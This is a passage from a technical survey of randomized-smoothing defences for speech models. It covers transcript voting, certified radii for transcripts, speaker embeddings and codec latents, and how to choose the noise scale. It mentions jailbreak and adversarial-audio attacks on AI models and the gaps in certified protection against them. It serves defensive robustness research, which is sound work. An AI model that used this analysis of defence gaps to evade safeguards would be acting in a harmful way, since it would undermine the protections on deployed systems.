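ROVER still does much worse than it would if the passes made independent errors. If the 27% error rate is taken as the chance that a pass gets a given word wrong, and the wrong passes always agree on the same mistake (the worst case for a vote), sixteen independent passes would elect the wrong word only about 3% of the time. The measured rate is 20%, so most of the errors must recur from pass to pass, presumably because the noise masks the same faint sounds each time. More votes cannot remove such errors. They call for a base model that copes better with noise, through either training on noisy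 speech or a speech enhancer that cleans the audio first (see the section on noise scale).

All these figures are for clean recordings to which the defender added noise. The section on adaptive attacks covers whether the vote itself makes an attack harder.

### Why 16 passes?

A graphics processor can run the speech model on many noisy copies in parallel, but ROVER merges the transcripts one after another, and each merge takes longer than the last. According to NIST's account of the aligner, the work grows with the product of the sizes of the two word networks being merged, counting every alternative word. Noisy transcripts disagree a lot, so the merged network keeps growing.

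In the worst case, where every transcript adds a new alternative in every slot, the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of passes. Combining 32 passes would then take about four times as long as combining 16, and combining 100 about forty times as long. Olivier and Raj chose 16 as a compromise between accuracy and running time, and put the practical limit at about 50. Certificates for classifiers use 10,000 draws or more, but voting on them takes almost no time because it only requires counting labels.

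### Later ways of combining answers

ROVER is still used to combine different models. *TID System for Speech-COSER Challenge 2026* (2026) applied it to recordings of elderly rural speakers. Voting among seven systems lowered the word error rate by about two points compared with the best single system. One of the most useful was a model that had performed worst before the team adapted it to this kind of speech, which fits Fiscus's idea that a system is useful partly because it makes different mistakes from the others. When one network transcribes noisy copies of the same recording, its mistakes vary much less. *MOVER* (2025) extends the method from a single speaker to meetings with several.

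Some systems also weight each vote by the recogniser's confidence, as *Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026) does. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Confidence scores cut the error rate on Fiscus's development data from 43.5% to 40.7%, but on the next year's test they cut the plain vote's error rate only from 39.7% to 39.5%, which was not statistically significant. Olivier and Raj found that confidence scores did not help with noisy copies, which is consistent with the result for averaged scores.

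Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding picks one complete transcript instead of assembling a new one. Given a set $H$ of $N$ transcripts, it returns the one most similar on average to the whole set:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in H}\ \frac1N\sum_{y'\in H}u(y,y'),$$

where $u$ is a measure of similarity between two texts. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, describes it as a generalisation of ROVER-style voting. The output is always a transcript that the model produced, so it is less likely to be a jumble of words, but it can be no better than the best one in the set. In the kitchen example, with the number of word edits as the measure of distance, passes 1, 2 and 4 tie for the most central transcript, and each has one error.

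Jinnai tested the method on Whisper. With the largest model and clean LibriSpeech recordings, MBR decoding with four transcripts lowered the word error rate from 3.6% to 3.1%, and 64 transcripts lowered it only to 2.9%. With background noise as loud as the speech, 64 transcripts lowered the rate from 8.1% to 5.7%. On a subset of the clean recordings, MBR decoding reached 3.3%, while the best of the 64 transcripts, chosen by comparing each with the correct transcript, averaged 1.3%.

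On recordings of meetings, the method raised the error rate from 38.0% to 56.8%. Many of the utterances were very short, such as "yeah" or "hmm". The similarity measure counts shared runs of words, so it drops to zero when one-word transcripts differ. This matters for voice commands, which are often just as short.

These gains were measured without smoothing. Jinnai's transcripts differ because the decoder chooses words at random according to their probabilities, while the audio stays the same. This random choice did not help wav2vec 2.0, whose character probabilities are so sharply peaked that it almost always produces the same text. Gaussian noise on the waveform would make its transcripts vary, so MBR decoding could replace ROVER in a smoothed recogniser. The amount of computation would still be a problem, because MBR compares every pair of transcripts and the number of pairs grows with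 $N^2$, though Jinnai notes that faster approximations exist.

Models that answer questions about a recording need a vote based on meaning, since two good answers may share few words. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian noise to nine copies of an image or audio input and keeps a tenth copy clean. A language model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The method sorts the vectors into two clusters and returns the answer nearest the centre of the larger one. This assumes that the noise defeats the attack in most copies. Su and colleagues tested the method only on images, where it cut the average success rate of jailbreaks (attacks that make a model produce forbidden content) from 41% to 24% on one model.

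Ordinary voting can also work if the set of possible answers is made small enough. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) does this for models that hold spoken conversations. An external judge assigns each reply to one of a finite set of meanings, and the smoothed model takes the most common meaning over 1,000 noisy draws. The method adds the noise to the model's internal representation of the sound instead of the waveform. Because the vote is over a few classes, the classifier theorem applies, but only to the meaning the judge assigns, so the wording of the reply can still change. Such a vote would suit a filter that only has to detect hateful clips, but not dictation, where the wording is the output.

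## What can be certified about a transcript or a voice match?

Two transcripts can differ in one word and still serve the same purpose, so a useful certificate for a speech recogniser has to tolerate small differences. Olivier and Raj allow for this by checking whether the transcript from each noisy pass is close enough to one chosen sentence. The check has only two outcomes, so the theorem for classifiers applies to it unchanged.

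### From transcripts to two classes

The procedure adapts CERTIFY:

1. Transcribe a few noisy copies of the clip and merge the transcripts with ROVER. The result is the candidate, $\tilde y$.
2. Choose an error threshold $k$ between 0 and 1.
3. Transcribe many fresh noisy copies. A pass succeeds if its WER, measured against the candidate, is below $k$.
4. From the number of successes, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the probability of success, then return a radius or abstain as CERTIFY does.

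In the notation of the classifier theorem, with $f$ now the recogniser, if

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\varepsilon),\tilde y)<k\big]\ \ge\ p\ >\ \tfrac12,$$

then for every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$,

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\delta+\varepsilon),\tilde y)<k\big]\ >\ \tfrac12 .$$

Olivier and Raj leave the choice of $k$ open and suggest fixing it at a value that suits the application. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the ten-second example clip contains 25 words, and each noisy pass disagrees with the candidate on any given word with probability 10%, independently. At $\sigma=0.01$ the certificate would be:

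| Threshold $k$ | Word errors allowed | Success probability | Certified radius | SNR at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.54 | 0.0009 | 87 dB |
| 20% | 4 | 0.90 | 0.013 | 64 dB |
| 30% | 7 | 0.998 | 0.028 | 57 dB |

A strict threshold gives almost no radius. A loose one gives a larger radius but lets more than a quarter of the words change.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that if an attacker moves the clip by less than $R$, more than half of all transcripts from single noisy passes still fall within $k$ of the candidate. It does not bound ROVER's merged output, which is what the user of a defended system sees.

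In an extreme case, ROVER can return the attacker's whole sentence even though most passes succeed. Suppose the sentence has 20 words, the threshold is 10%, and the attacked clip yields 100 noisy transcripts. Of these, 49 are the attacker's sentence, which differs from the candidate in every word. The other 51 count as successes because 11 match the candidate exactly and 40 have only one wrong word each. If those 40 errors are the attacker's words and fall two to a slot, every slot has 51 votes for the attacker's word and 49 for the candidate's. Errors are unlikely to line up this way, but the theorem does not rule it out.

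The vote is safer well inside the radius. With $p=0.99$, at least 88% of passes still succeed under a perturbation half as long as $R$. A wrong word can win a slot only if at least half of all passes have that slot wrong. Failed passes make up at most 12% of the total, so successful passes must make up at least another 38%. Each successful pass is within $k$ of the candidate, which limits how many slots this can happen in. If the alignment is perfect and the sampled passes match these proportions, the merged output is within about $2.3k$ of the candidate. Olivier and Raj do not give a bound of this kind.

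The candidate transcript may also be wrong. The procedure measures WER against the recogniser's own output, because nobody has the correct transcript when the system is in use. DeepSpeech2 with ROVER still had a 20% WER on clean recordings at $\sigma=0.01$, so a transcript within 10% of its candidate could be about 30% away from what the speaker said. WER also counts every word error equally, so dropping "not" from a 25-word instruction changes it by only 4%.

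Olivier and Raj word the result more strongly in their appendix. Their Proposition 3 states that, unless the procedure abstains, "the model predicts" the candidate to within a WER of $k$ everywhere inside the radius, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Their proof supports only the weaker claim that a single noisy pass is more likely than not to produce a transcript within a WER of $k$ of the candidate, although "the model" could be read as the whole defended system, including the vote.

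### The radius on a ten-second clip

Olivier and Raj published no certified radius for any recording, but the formula gives an estimate. For the ten-second clip with $\sigma=0.01$ and a success probability of 0.99, the radius is $0.01\times2.33=0.023$. The clip's norm is 20, so the guarantee covers perturbations with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 59 dB or higher. The perturbation in a 35 dB attack is about 15 times as large as the radius.

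Certifying 35 dB at the same success probability would need a noise scale of about 0.15, nearly 10 dB louder than the speech. Even if all 100,000 passes succeeded, $\sigma$ would have to be 0.093, almost twice the speech level. The largest Whisper model already lost about a third of its words when white noise was only as loud as the speech, so a success rate near 100% is not possible at these noise levels unless $k$ is so large that the certificate is meaningless.

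### Is certification too expensive?

Olivier and Raj did not run the procedure because tens of thousands of passes per sentence would have taken too long on their single graphics card. ROVER was not the obstacle, because it merges only the few transcripts that form the candidate. The time needed to compare the later transcripts with the candidate is proportional to the number of passes.

A smaller radius needs fewer passes. If every pass succeeds, 688 of them establish a success probability of 0.99 at $\alpha=0.001$. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, estimate how the average radius shrinks with the number of draws $n$. Provided that most vote shares exceed 0.7, it is roughly

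$$1-1.64\,\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt n}$$

of the radius that unlimited draws would give, where $z_\alpha=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)$, or 3.29 at $\alpha=0.001$. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, with a second language model sorting the answers into harmful and harmless. A hundred passes kept about half the radius that 10,000 passes gave. On four A100 processors, 100 passes took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. At those speeds the small radius is a bigger problem for speech than the computing time.

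Using a second model to judge answers requires an assumption about its errors that a WER threshold avoids. Seferis and colleagues prove that an imperfect judge does not invalidate the certificate if it errs less than half the time and equally often in both directions. But a judge can make one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose it labels 30% of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake. If only 45% of the answers are harmless, the judge will label 61.5% as harmless, and the procedure will certify the wrong class.

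Grouping replies by meaning does not remove the limit on the certified radius either. Shamsaie and Modarressi certify the meaning of a spoken reply and report a radius of 0.616 at $\sigma=0.25$, measured in their model's internal representation of sound. That equals $2.46\sigma$, the largest radius that 1,000 draws can certify at $\alpha=0.001$, even when all of them agree. They translate it into an input budget of about −26 dB. The attacks in their experiments were all larger, from −20 to 0 dB. They call the certificate a guaranteed floor and rely on experiments for anything above it.

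### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) bounds how far the output the user receives can move when the input is perturbed. The method works wherever there is a distance $d$ between outputs. The base model processes many noisy copies of the input, and the smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the results. For transcripts, a ball would be all the sentences within a given number of word edits of a central one.

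The proof is short. Let $z$ be the smoothed output for the clean clip, and let $R_{\text{out}}$ be a radius large enough that the ball around $z$ would still hold more than half of the outputs after any attack of size $\epsilon_1$. The smoothed output $z'$ for an attacked clip is the centre of the smallest ball holding at least half of that clip's outputs, so the radius of its ball is at most $R_{\text{out}}$. One ball holds at least half of the outputs and the other holds more than half, so they must share some output $y$. The distance from $z$ to $y$ is at most $R_{\text{out}}$, and so is the distance from $y$ to $z'$. Therefore

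$$d(z,z')\le 2R_{\text{out}} .$$

The two-class theorem gives $R_{\text{out}}$. For a perturbation of length $\sigma$, the ball must hold more than 84% of the clean clip's outputs. Kumar and Goldstein add a small margin for sampling error.

Finding the smallest ball exactly is intractable for many distances, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which loosens the bound to $3R_{\text{out}}$. For transcripts, this would closely resemble MBR decoding with the median in place of the average, so a few very wrong transcripts could not pull the choice towards them.

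WER is a poor choice of distance for this argument because it divides by the length of the reference, so swapping the two transcripts can change it. "Please stop" has a WER of 100% against the reference "stop", but "stop" has a WER of 50% against the reference "please stop". WER also breaks the triangle inequality, which the proof uses to bound the distance from $z$ to $z'$ by the sum of the distances from $z$ to $y$ and from $y$ to $z'$. "Please wait" has a WER of 50% against "please stop", and "please stop" has a WER of 100% against "stop", but "please wait" has a WER of 200% against "stop", which is more than the sum of 150%.

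The plain count of word edits is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, because any edit can be reversed by a single edit and two lists of edits can be applied one after the other. One would therefore certify a number of edits, then divide it by the length of the smoothed transcript. Kumar and Goldstein also allow distances that satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor, but the bound grows by that factor.

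The method was tested on images, not speech. For a face detector and perturbations of length $2\sigma$, the median guarantee over 50 photographs was that the box around the face would overlap the original box by at least 80%. Each example took one to three minutes.

The certified bounds would probably be weaker on speech. In the 25-word example, 90% of passes lie within four edits of the candidate. If the candidate is the central transcript and the perturbation has length $\sigma=0.01$, which is 66 dB below the speech, $R_{\text{out}}$ would be 4 and the certified bound on the change would be 12 edits, nearly half the sentence. Olivier and Raj thought center smoothing might give a tighter bound on WER than their own reduction, but left the question open.

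### Certifying a voice match

Speaker identification is closer to classification, since the answer is one name from a list. But the list grows whenever somebody enrols, so the network usually has no fixed output for each speaker. Instead, the system converts the clip to a vector of length 1, called an embedding, and compares it with one stored centroid per speaker. Each centroid is the normalised average of the embeddings of a few recordings. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024) certify this comparison in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*. They call the setting "few-shot" because each centroid comes from only one, five or ten recordings.

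The smoothed embedding $g(x)$ is the average embedding over many noisy copies of the clip. Let $c_1$ be the nearest centroid and $c_2$ the second nearest. The certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\phi),\qquad \phi=\frac12+\frac{g(x)\cdot(c_1-c_2)}{2\,\|c_1-c_2\|_2}.$$

The score $\phi$ replaces the vote share. It exceeds 1/2 when the smoothed embedding is closer to $c_1$ than to $c_2$. Like the vote share, $\phi$ is an average over the noise of a number between 0 and 1, so the same limit applies to how fast it can change as the input changes.

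Korzh and colleagues used VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from YouTube videos. By default they enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each and tested three-second clips from 118 of them, with $\sigma=0.01$ and up to 100,000 noisy copies. Without smoothing, the ECAPA-TDNN model identified 95.0% of clips correctly and Pyannote 88.3%. Smoothing raised the equal error rate, the point at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for Pyannote. Computing a certificate took about 30 seconds with Pyannote and 120 with ECAPA-TDNN.

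The certified radii are tiny. In the default setting, the plots of certified accuracy extend to radii of about 0.003 for Pyannote and 0.004 for ECAPA-TDNN. A three-second clip with an RMS level of 0.05 has an L2 norm of 11, so these radii correspond to a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 70 dB. An attack at 35 dB would be about 50 times as large. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.05 extends the plots to between 0.010 and 0.015, but the noise is then as loud as the speech in this example.

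This is partly due to geometry. If the smoothed embedding sits exactly on the right centroid and the nearest rival lies at a right angle to it, $\phi$ is only 0.85 and the radius is $1.05\sigma$. A rival at 60 degrees reduces the radius to $0.67\sigma$. Ordinary smoothing, which takes one vote per noisy copy, has no such limit, and 100,000 unanimous votes would certify $3.81\sigma$. Korzh and colleagues also ran ordinary smoothing and found that it gave larger radii. They defend the embedding method by arguing that it needs no class probabilities, but a system like this one could also count votes without them, because the nearest centroid gives each noisy copy a label.

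The published procedure computes a confidence interval for the distance to every centroid, and all the intervals must hold at once. Korzh and colleagues give the total failure probability as $1-(1-\alpha)^{K+1}$ for $K$ speakers, which is 67% with their defaults of $\alpha=0.001$ and $K=1118$. The true failure rate is probably far lower, because the intervals are conservative, but the procedure does not guarantee 99.9% confidence. Their algorithm also draws more copies and checks again until the nearest centroids separate, and the formula does not account for these repeated checks. Tightening $\alpha$ to about one in a million would correct for the number of intervals and widen the margin on $\phi$ by only 40%.

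The other weakness is in the theorem. Korzh and colleagues' proof compares only the two nearest centroids, so the formula can overstate the radius when a more distant rival has a closer decision boundary. For example, suppose embeddings lie on a circle, with the smoothed embedding at 0 degrees, the right speaker at 10 and two rivals at 40 and −45. The rival at 40 is nearer, but its boundary with the right speaker is at 25 degrees, while the other rival's is at −17.5, which is closer to the smoothed embedding. Computing $\phi$ against every centroid and keeping the smallest value would fix this without any extra passes through the network.

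The method does not cover speaker verification, where a system such as a telephone bank checks one claimed identity against a threshold, because the theorem needs two centroids to compare. The same mathematics could be adapted, because the similarity to a single centroid, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is also an average of bounded numbers. Noise therefore limits how much a perturbation of a given size can move it towards the threshold. Korzh and colleagues note that a certificate holds for one recording and does not carry over to the next recording of the same person. It also offers no protection against a cloned voice, since an attacker who synthesises a new clip does not need to stay close to an old one.

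## Which signal does a certified radius protect?

Before a neural network processes a recording, software usually resamples it, adjusts its volume, cuts or pads it to a standard length and often converts it to a spectrogram. A smoothing defence can add Gaussian noise at any point in this chain. The certified radius is a distance between signals at that point, whether they are waveforms, spectrograms or the internal vectors of an audio codec.

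Steps after the noise need no extra proof, because they count as part of the base model and the theorem holds for any base model. Steps before the noise can enlarge the attacker's perturbation on its way there. Lecuyer and colleagues, whose PixelDP was the first defence of this kind, measure the enlargement by the sensitivity of the earlier steps, also known as their Lipschitz constant:

$$\Lambda=\max_{x\neq x'}\frac{\|\psi(x)-\psi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2},$$

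where $\psi$ stands for everything that happens before the noise. A radius of $R$ at the noise guarantees a radius of $R/\Lambda$ on the original recording. If the noise goes straight onto the waveform, $\Lambda=1$. Each further layer multiplies its own bound into the total, which soon becomes far too pessimistic, so Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early. They also rule out connections that carry the signal around the noise, since a perturbation could take the same route.

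### Long and loud recordings

The radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ whatever the length or volume of the clip, while the clip's own norm grows with both. The SNR at the edge of the certified region is therefore

$$\mathrm{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{RMS}}{\sigma}+10\log_{10}n-20\log_{10}\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The first term is the level of the recording above the noise. The second term grows with the clip's length, adding 42 dB for one second at 16 kHz and 52 dB for ten seconds. The table shows the result for $\sigma=0.01$ and 10,000 unanimous draws, which always give a radius of 0.032.

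| Length | RMS level 0.05 | RMS level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 46 dB | 52 dB |
| 5 seconds | 53 dB | 59 dB |
| 10 seconds | 56 dB | 62 dB |

A higher signal-to-noise ratio at the certified radius means that the guarantee covers only quieter perturbations. At 35 dB, an attacker can use a perturbation of norm 0.11 on the quiet one-second clip and 0.71 on the loud ten-second clip, but the certified radius is the same for both.

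Longer inputs sometimes make up for this by tolerating more noise. Cohen and colleagues observed that higher-resolution images stay recognisable under stronger noise in each pixel. A steady sound such as rain might behave the same way, because every extra second repeats the evidence. But an extra second of speech usually brings new words, which the model also has to recognise through the noise.

The defender can remove the effect of volume by scaling every clip to the same RMS level before adding noise. The system calculates the scaling from the clip it receives, which the attacker may have altered. For a perturbation at 35 dB SNR, however, the relative distance between the rescaled original and altered clips exceeds the perturbation's relative size by less than 0.01%. A certificate stated as an SNR therefore applies to the original recording almost unchanged.

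### One radius, two datasets

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from *RRISE*, compares adding noise to the waveform with adding it to spectral features and with processing the noisy waveform again before classification. The experiments used Speech Commands, which contains one-second spoken keywords in 12 classes, and ESC-50, which contains five-second environmental sounds. The Speech Commands test set has 5,074 clips, and the ESC-50 results come from five rounds of 400 test clips each. Results for both datasets are averaged over three training runs.

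The classifier was a small convolutional network trained on waveforms with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.005. Certification used 100 noise draws to choose a label and 10,000 to bound its share of the vote, at $\alpha=0.001$. In these results for noise on the waveform, accuracy is the share of test clips that the smoothed model labels correctly with a certified radius above zero.

| $\sigma$ | Median radius | Speech Commands: accuracy | Speech Commands: median SNR | ESC-50: accuracy | ESC-50: median SNR |
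|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.007996 | 92.25% | 84.0 dB | 68.70% | 91.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.015993 | 92.55% | 78.0 dB | 68.53% | 85.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.031986 | 92.65% | 71.9 dB | 68.17% | 78.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.063972 | 92.10% | 65.9 dB | 65.53% | 72.9 dB |

The median radius is $3.20\sigma$ on both datasets because that is the largest radius 10,000 draws can certify. The typical clip received the same label on every draw, so the number of draws determines the median, which gives no other information about the datasets or the model.

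Park and colleagues attribute the 7 dB gap between the datasets to different waveform energies. The energies differ only because the clips differ in length. The reported SNRs match clips scaled to an RMS level of 1. At that level, a one-second clip has a norm of 126.5 and a five-second clip has a norm of 282.8, a ratio of $\sqrt5$, or 7.0 dB.

This scaling also makes noise with a given $\sigma$ much weaker relative to the signal. At an RMS level of 1, noise with $\sigma=0.01$ is 40 dB below the recording. In Olivier and Raj's experiments, noise with the same $\sigma$ was about 14 dB below speech with an RMS level of 0.05. The largest noise scale in the table, 0.02, is equivalent to only 0.001 at that speech level, which explains why it hardly affects keyword accuracy.

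The certificates are correspondingly small. Even at $\sigma=0.02$, no keyword clip can be certified against perturbations at an SNR below 65.9 dB, and an attack at 35 dB has an L2 norm 35 times as large as one at that limit. An accuracy figure that counts any radius above zero does not show this, so the share of clips certified at a stated SNR would be more informative.

### Processing the noisy waveform again

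Many audio programs clip samples to the range from −1 to 1 or rescale a waveform after changing it. If this happens after the noise is added, the certificate remains valid, but it applies to the whole system, including the clipping or rescaling. Park and colleagues tested three such steps at $\sigma=0.0025$, measuring the distance between the processed noisy clip and the clean one, divided by the norm of the noise. With no further processing, this ratio is 1. Because the clips have an RMS level of 1, multiplying the ratio by $\sigma$ gives the distance as a fraction of the clean clip's norm.

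| Step after the noise | Ratio, Speech Commands | Ratio, ESC-50 | Share of clip's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.25% |
| Rescaling to the clean RMS level | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.25% |
| Clipping to ±1 | 272 | 231 | 68% and 58% |
| Rescaling the peak | 351 | 351 | 88% |

Park and colleagues conclude that clipping and peak rescaling change "the effective perturbation norm" by factors in the hundreds. Most of this change is to the clean signal and would occur without noise. At an RMS level of 1, the louder samples of speech lie well outside ±1, so clipping distorts the speech itself. On the usual amplitude scale, where speech at an RMS level of 0.05 might peak at 0.4, clipping at ±1 would do almost nothing.

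The peak figure does not match the printed formula, which multiplies the noisy clip by the ratio of the clean peak to the noisy peak. Noise this weak barely changes the peak, so the ratio should be close to 1. A movement of 88% means that processing reduced the clip to about an eighth of its original amplitude. Dividing each clip by its own peak would have this effect if the clean peaks were around eight times the RMS level, which is plausible for speech.

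Clipping also lowered certified accuracy by about 12 points on Speech Commands, to 80.05%, and by 15 points on ESC-50, to 53.70%. Processing after the noise changes the certified function but leaves the set of perturbations covered by the certificate the same. Park and colleagues state this correctly in their theory section, but when discussing the clipping result they write that the set changes. A simpler explanation for the lost accuracy is that the network was trained on undistorted recordings and then had to classify badly distorted ones.

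They recommend that audio studies report what is certified (the waveform, features or something else), where the noise enters, how the system sets the volume, the raw radius, the radius relative to the signal and any processing after the noise. For faults such as microphone noise or transmission errors, they advise adding noise to the waveform at a fixed volume. Their results suggest that studies should also report the clip length and the number of draws, since these account for the 7 dB gap and the identical medians.

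### Noise on a spectrogram

Many audio classifiers work on log-mel features, which record how much energy a sound has at each pitch over time. Park and colleagues compute them from windows of 400 samples (25 milliseconds), starting a new window every 10 milliseconds. They measure the energy at each frequency in a window, add it up in 64 bands that are wider at higher pitches, and take the logarithm. A one-second clip becomes about 6,400 numbers.

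At $\sigma=0.02$, log-mel smoothing certified 68.42% of ESC-50 clips with some radius above zero, compared with 65.53% for waveform smoothing. On Speech Commands, log-mel smoothing certified 91.59% and waveform smoothing 92.10%. Park and colleagues warn against taking the ESC-50 figures to show that log-mel smoothing is better, since its certificate covers changes to features, while the waveform certificate covers changes to sound. The ESC-50 gap is also about as large as the reported variation in the waveform result, ±2.95 points. The two noise scales have different units, so using 0.02 for both does not make the noise equally strong.

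A radius in log-mel space does not translate into a radius on the waveform. Flipping the sign of every sample leaves the features unchanged, although it moves the waveform by twice its norm. Conversely, a very quiet sound during a pause can change the features a lot. For example, if the recording has amplitude 0.0001 in some band during a pause, a perturbation of amplitude 0.001 in that band raises the energy about a hundredfold and its natural logarithm by about 4.6. During a vowel with amplitude 0.05, the same perturbation raises the logarithm by at most 0.04. The logarithm's sensitivity grows without limit as the recording approaches silence, unless the software adds a small constant to the energy first.

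The log-mel certificate does not cover even an ordinary change of volume. If the features are natural logarithms of energy, turning the volume up by 1 dB adds 0.23 to each of the 6,400 numbers, which is an L2 distance of 18. The largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 draws at $\sigma=0.02$ is 0.064, which covers a change of about 0.0035 dB. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the volume before they compute the features.

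Smoothing can instead certify volume changes directly. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves a version of the theorem for any transformation whose settings add up when it is applied twice, and includes an experiment on the volume of one-second clips. Volume in decibels has this property, since 2 dB followed by 3 dB is 5 dB. The defender runs the classifier on copies at random volumes and takes a vote. If the random volume changes have a standard deviation of 2 dB and 97.7% of the copies agree, no change of less than 4 dB can alter the answer. This certificate covers a useful range of volumes, but it does not protect against an added perturbation.

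### Noise inside a codec

A neural audio codec compresses sound into a short sequence of codes. Mimi, the codec introduced in *Moshi* (2024) for a spoken-dialogue model, turns every 80 milliseconds of sound into a latent vector of 512 numbers. A quantiser then approximates each vector with entries from eight fixed lists, and the dialogue model receives only these entries. Shamsaie and Modarressi add their noise between the encoder and the quantiser of such a system. The quantiser's abrupt jumps do not affect the proof because they come after the noise.

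Their noise is stronger in some directions than in others. They measure how the latent vectors assigned to the same codebook entry vary, summarise this in a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and draw noise with covariance $\sigma^2\Sigma$. Rescaling each direction so that the noise becomes uniform reduces the problem to the ordinary theorem, and scaling back gives the certified region

$$\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta_z\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

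where $\delta_z$ is the change in the latent vectors. This region is an ellipsoid, long in the directions where the codec's vectors vary a lot and short in the others. The 0.616 limit mentioned earlier, for $\sigma=0.25$ and 1,000 draws, applies to its radius in the rescaled coordinates.

The largest ordinary ball inside the ellipsoid has only $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ times the ellipsoid's own radius, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the noise's variance in its weakest direction divided by the average variance. Shamsaie and Modarressi report that 47.0% of decisions have a certificate at an L2 radius of 0.5. If this is the ball's radius, the weakest direction must have at least 66% of the average variance, so the ellipsoid would be nearly round. That seems inconsistent with their description of the codec's vectors as strongly uneven, so the 0.5 may be the ellipsoid's own radius instead.

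The theorem requires the same noise distribution at the clean point and at the attacked point, so Shamsaie and Modarressi fix $\Sigma$ when they certify a clean recording. In use, however, the system has to choose $\Sigma$ from the recording it receives. If an attack pushed a vector towards a different codebook entry, the system would choose a different $\Sigma$, and the clean recording's certificate would not apply to the resulting smoothed model. Using a single $\Sigma$ for all inputs, which they mention as an alternative, avoids this problem.

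### From latent vectors back to sound

An attacker changes the waveform, so a latent radius has to be divided by the encoder's Lipschitz constant to give a waveform radius. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated this constant on 10,000 five-second recordings by searching for the direction in which a small change to the waveform moves the latent vectors most. The median was 2.4 and the 95th percentile 3.7. Dividing the latent radius of 0.616 by 3.7 gives a waveform radius of 0.17. On a five-second clip at 24 kHz with an RMS level of 0.05, a perturbation of that size gives an SNR of about 40 dB. Their input budget of −26 dB is measured from a different reference, the level at which the speech would stop masking the perturbation.

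This would be a strong result if the conversion were a proof, but they call it heuristic. One recording in twenty had an estimate above 3.7. The estimates also describe the encoder's slope at particular recordings, and the slope may be steeper a short distance away, where the attacker can go. If the true constant were 10, the certified waveform radius would drop to 0.06. (The attack results for this system come from a version that adds no noise in use, and the section on adversarial training discusses them.)

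If the encoder's constant $\Lambda$ is known, a latent radius can be converted into a waveform radius. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, built the first part of an image classifier from layers that preserve distances, so $\Lambda=1$ and the latent radius also holds for the image. On CIFAR-10, this cut the time per certificate from about 12 seconds to 8 and lowered performance by 1.5% to 5.9%, depending on the noise scale. They also show that rescaling the latent vectors does not increase the certified input radius. If the encoder multiplied all its outputs by ten and the defender used ten times the noise, the latent radius would be ten times larger but the waveform radius would stay the same. A latent radius of 0.616 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $\Lambda$.

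Shamsaie and Modarressi leave a constrained encoder to future work and suggest limiting how much each layer can amplify its input. That works for convolutions, but Mimi's encoder also has an eight-layer Transformer just before the quantiser. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard attention, the central operation of a Transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because it multiplies the input by itself. The constant is finite for waveforms between −1 and 1, but a provable bound on it could be too large to leave a useful radius. Some replacements for attention have a known constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

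## How much noise should be added?

The certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, so it grows with the noise scale $\sigma$ if the vote share $p_A$ stays the same. But more noise also makes the base model wrong more often, which lowers $p_A$. Suppose a classifier gives the one-second command clip the right label on 99% of noisy copies at $\sigma=0.01$, 95% at 0.02, 75% at 0.05 and 55% at 0.1. The radii are then 0.023, 0.033, 0.034 and 0.013. With a little more noise, the right label would lose its majority and the clip would get no certificate.

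### From sigma to decibels

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an RMS level of $\sigma$, so speech stands above it by

$$20\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{RMS}}{\sigma}\ \text{dB}.$$

The table applies this to the example clips, which have an RMS level of 0.05. The last two columns give the largest radius certifiable at $\alpha=0.001$ when all 100,000 draws agree, and the SNR of a perturbation of that size on the one-second clip.

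| $\sigma$ | Speech level relative to noise | Largest radius | SNR at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | +20 dB | 0.019 | 50 dB |
| 0.01 | +14 dB | 0.038 | 44 dB |
| 0.02 | +8 dB | 0.076 | 38 dB |
| 0.05 | 0 dB | 0.19 | 30 dB |
| 0.1 | −6 dB | 0.38 | 24 dB |
| 0.5 | −20 dB | 1.9 | 10 dB |
| 1.0 | −26 dB | 3.8 | 4 dB |

A value of $\sigma$ means nothing without the amplitude scale. Software that keeps samples as 16-bit integers would write 0.01 as 328.

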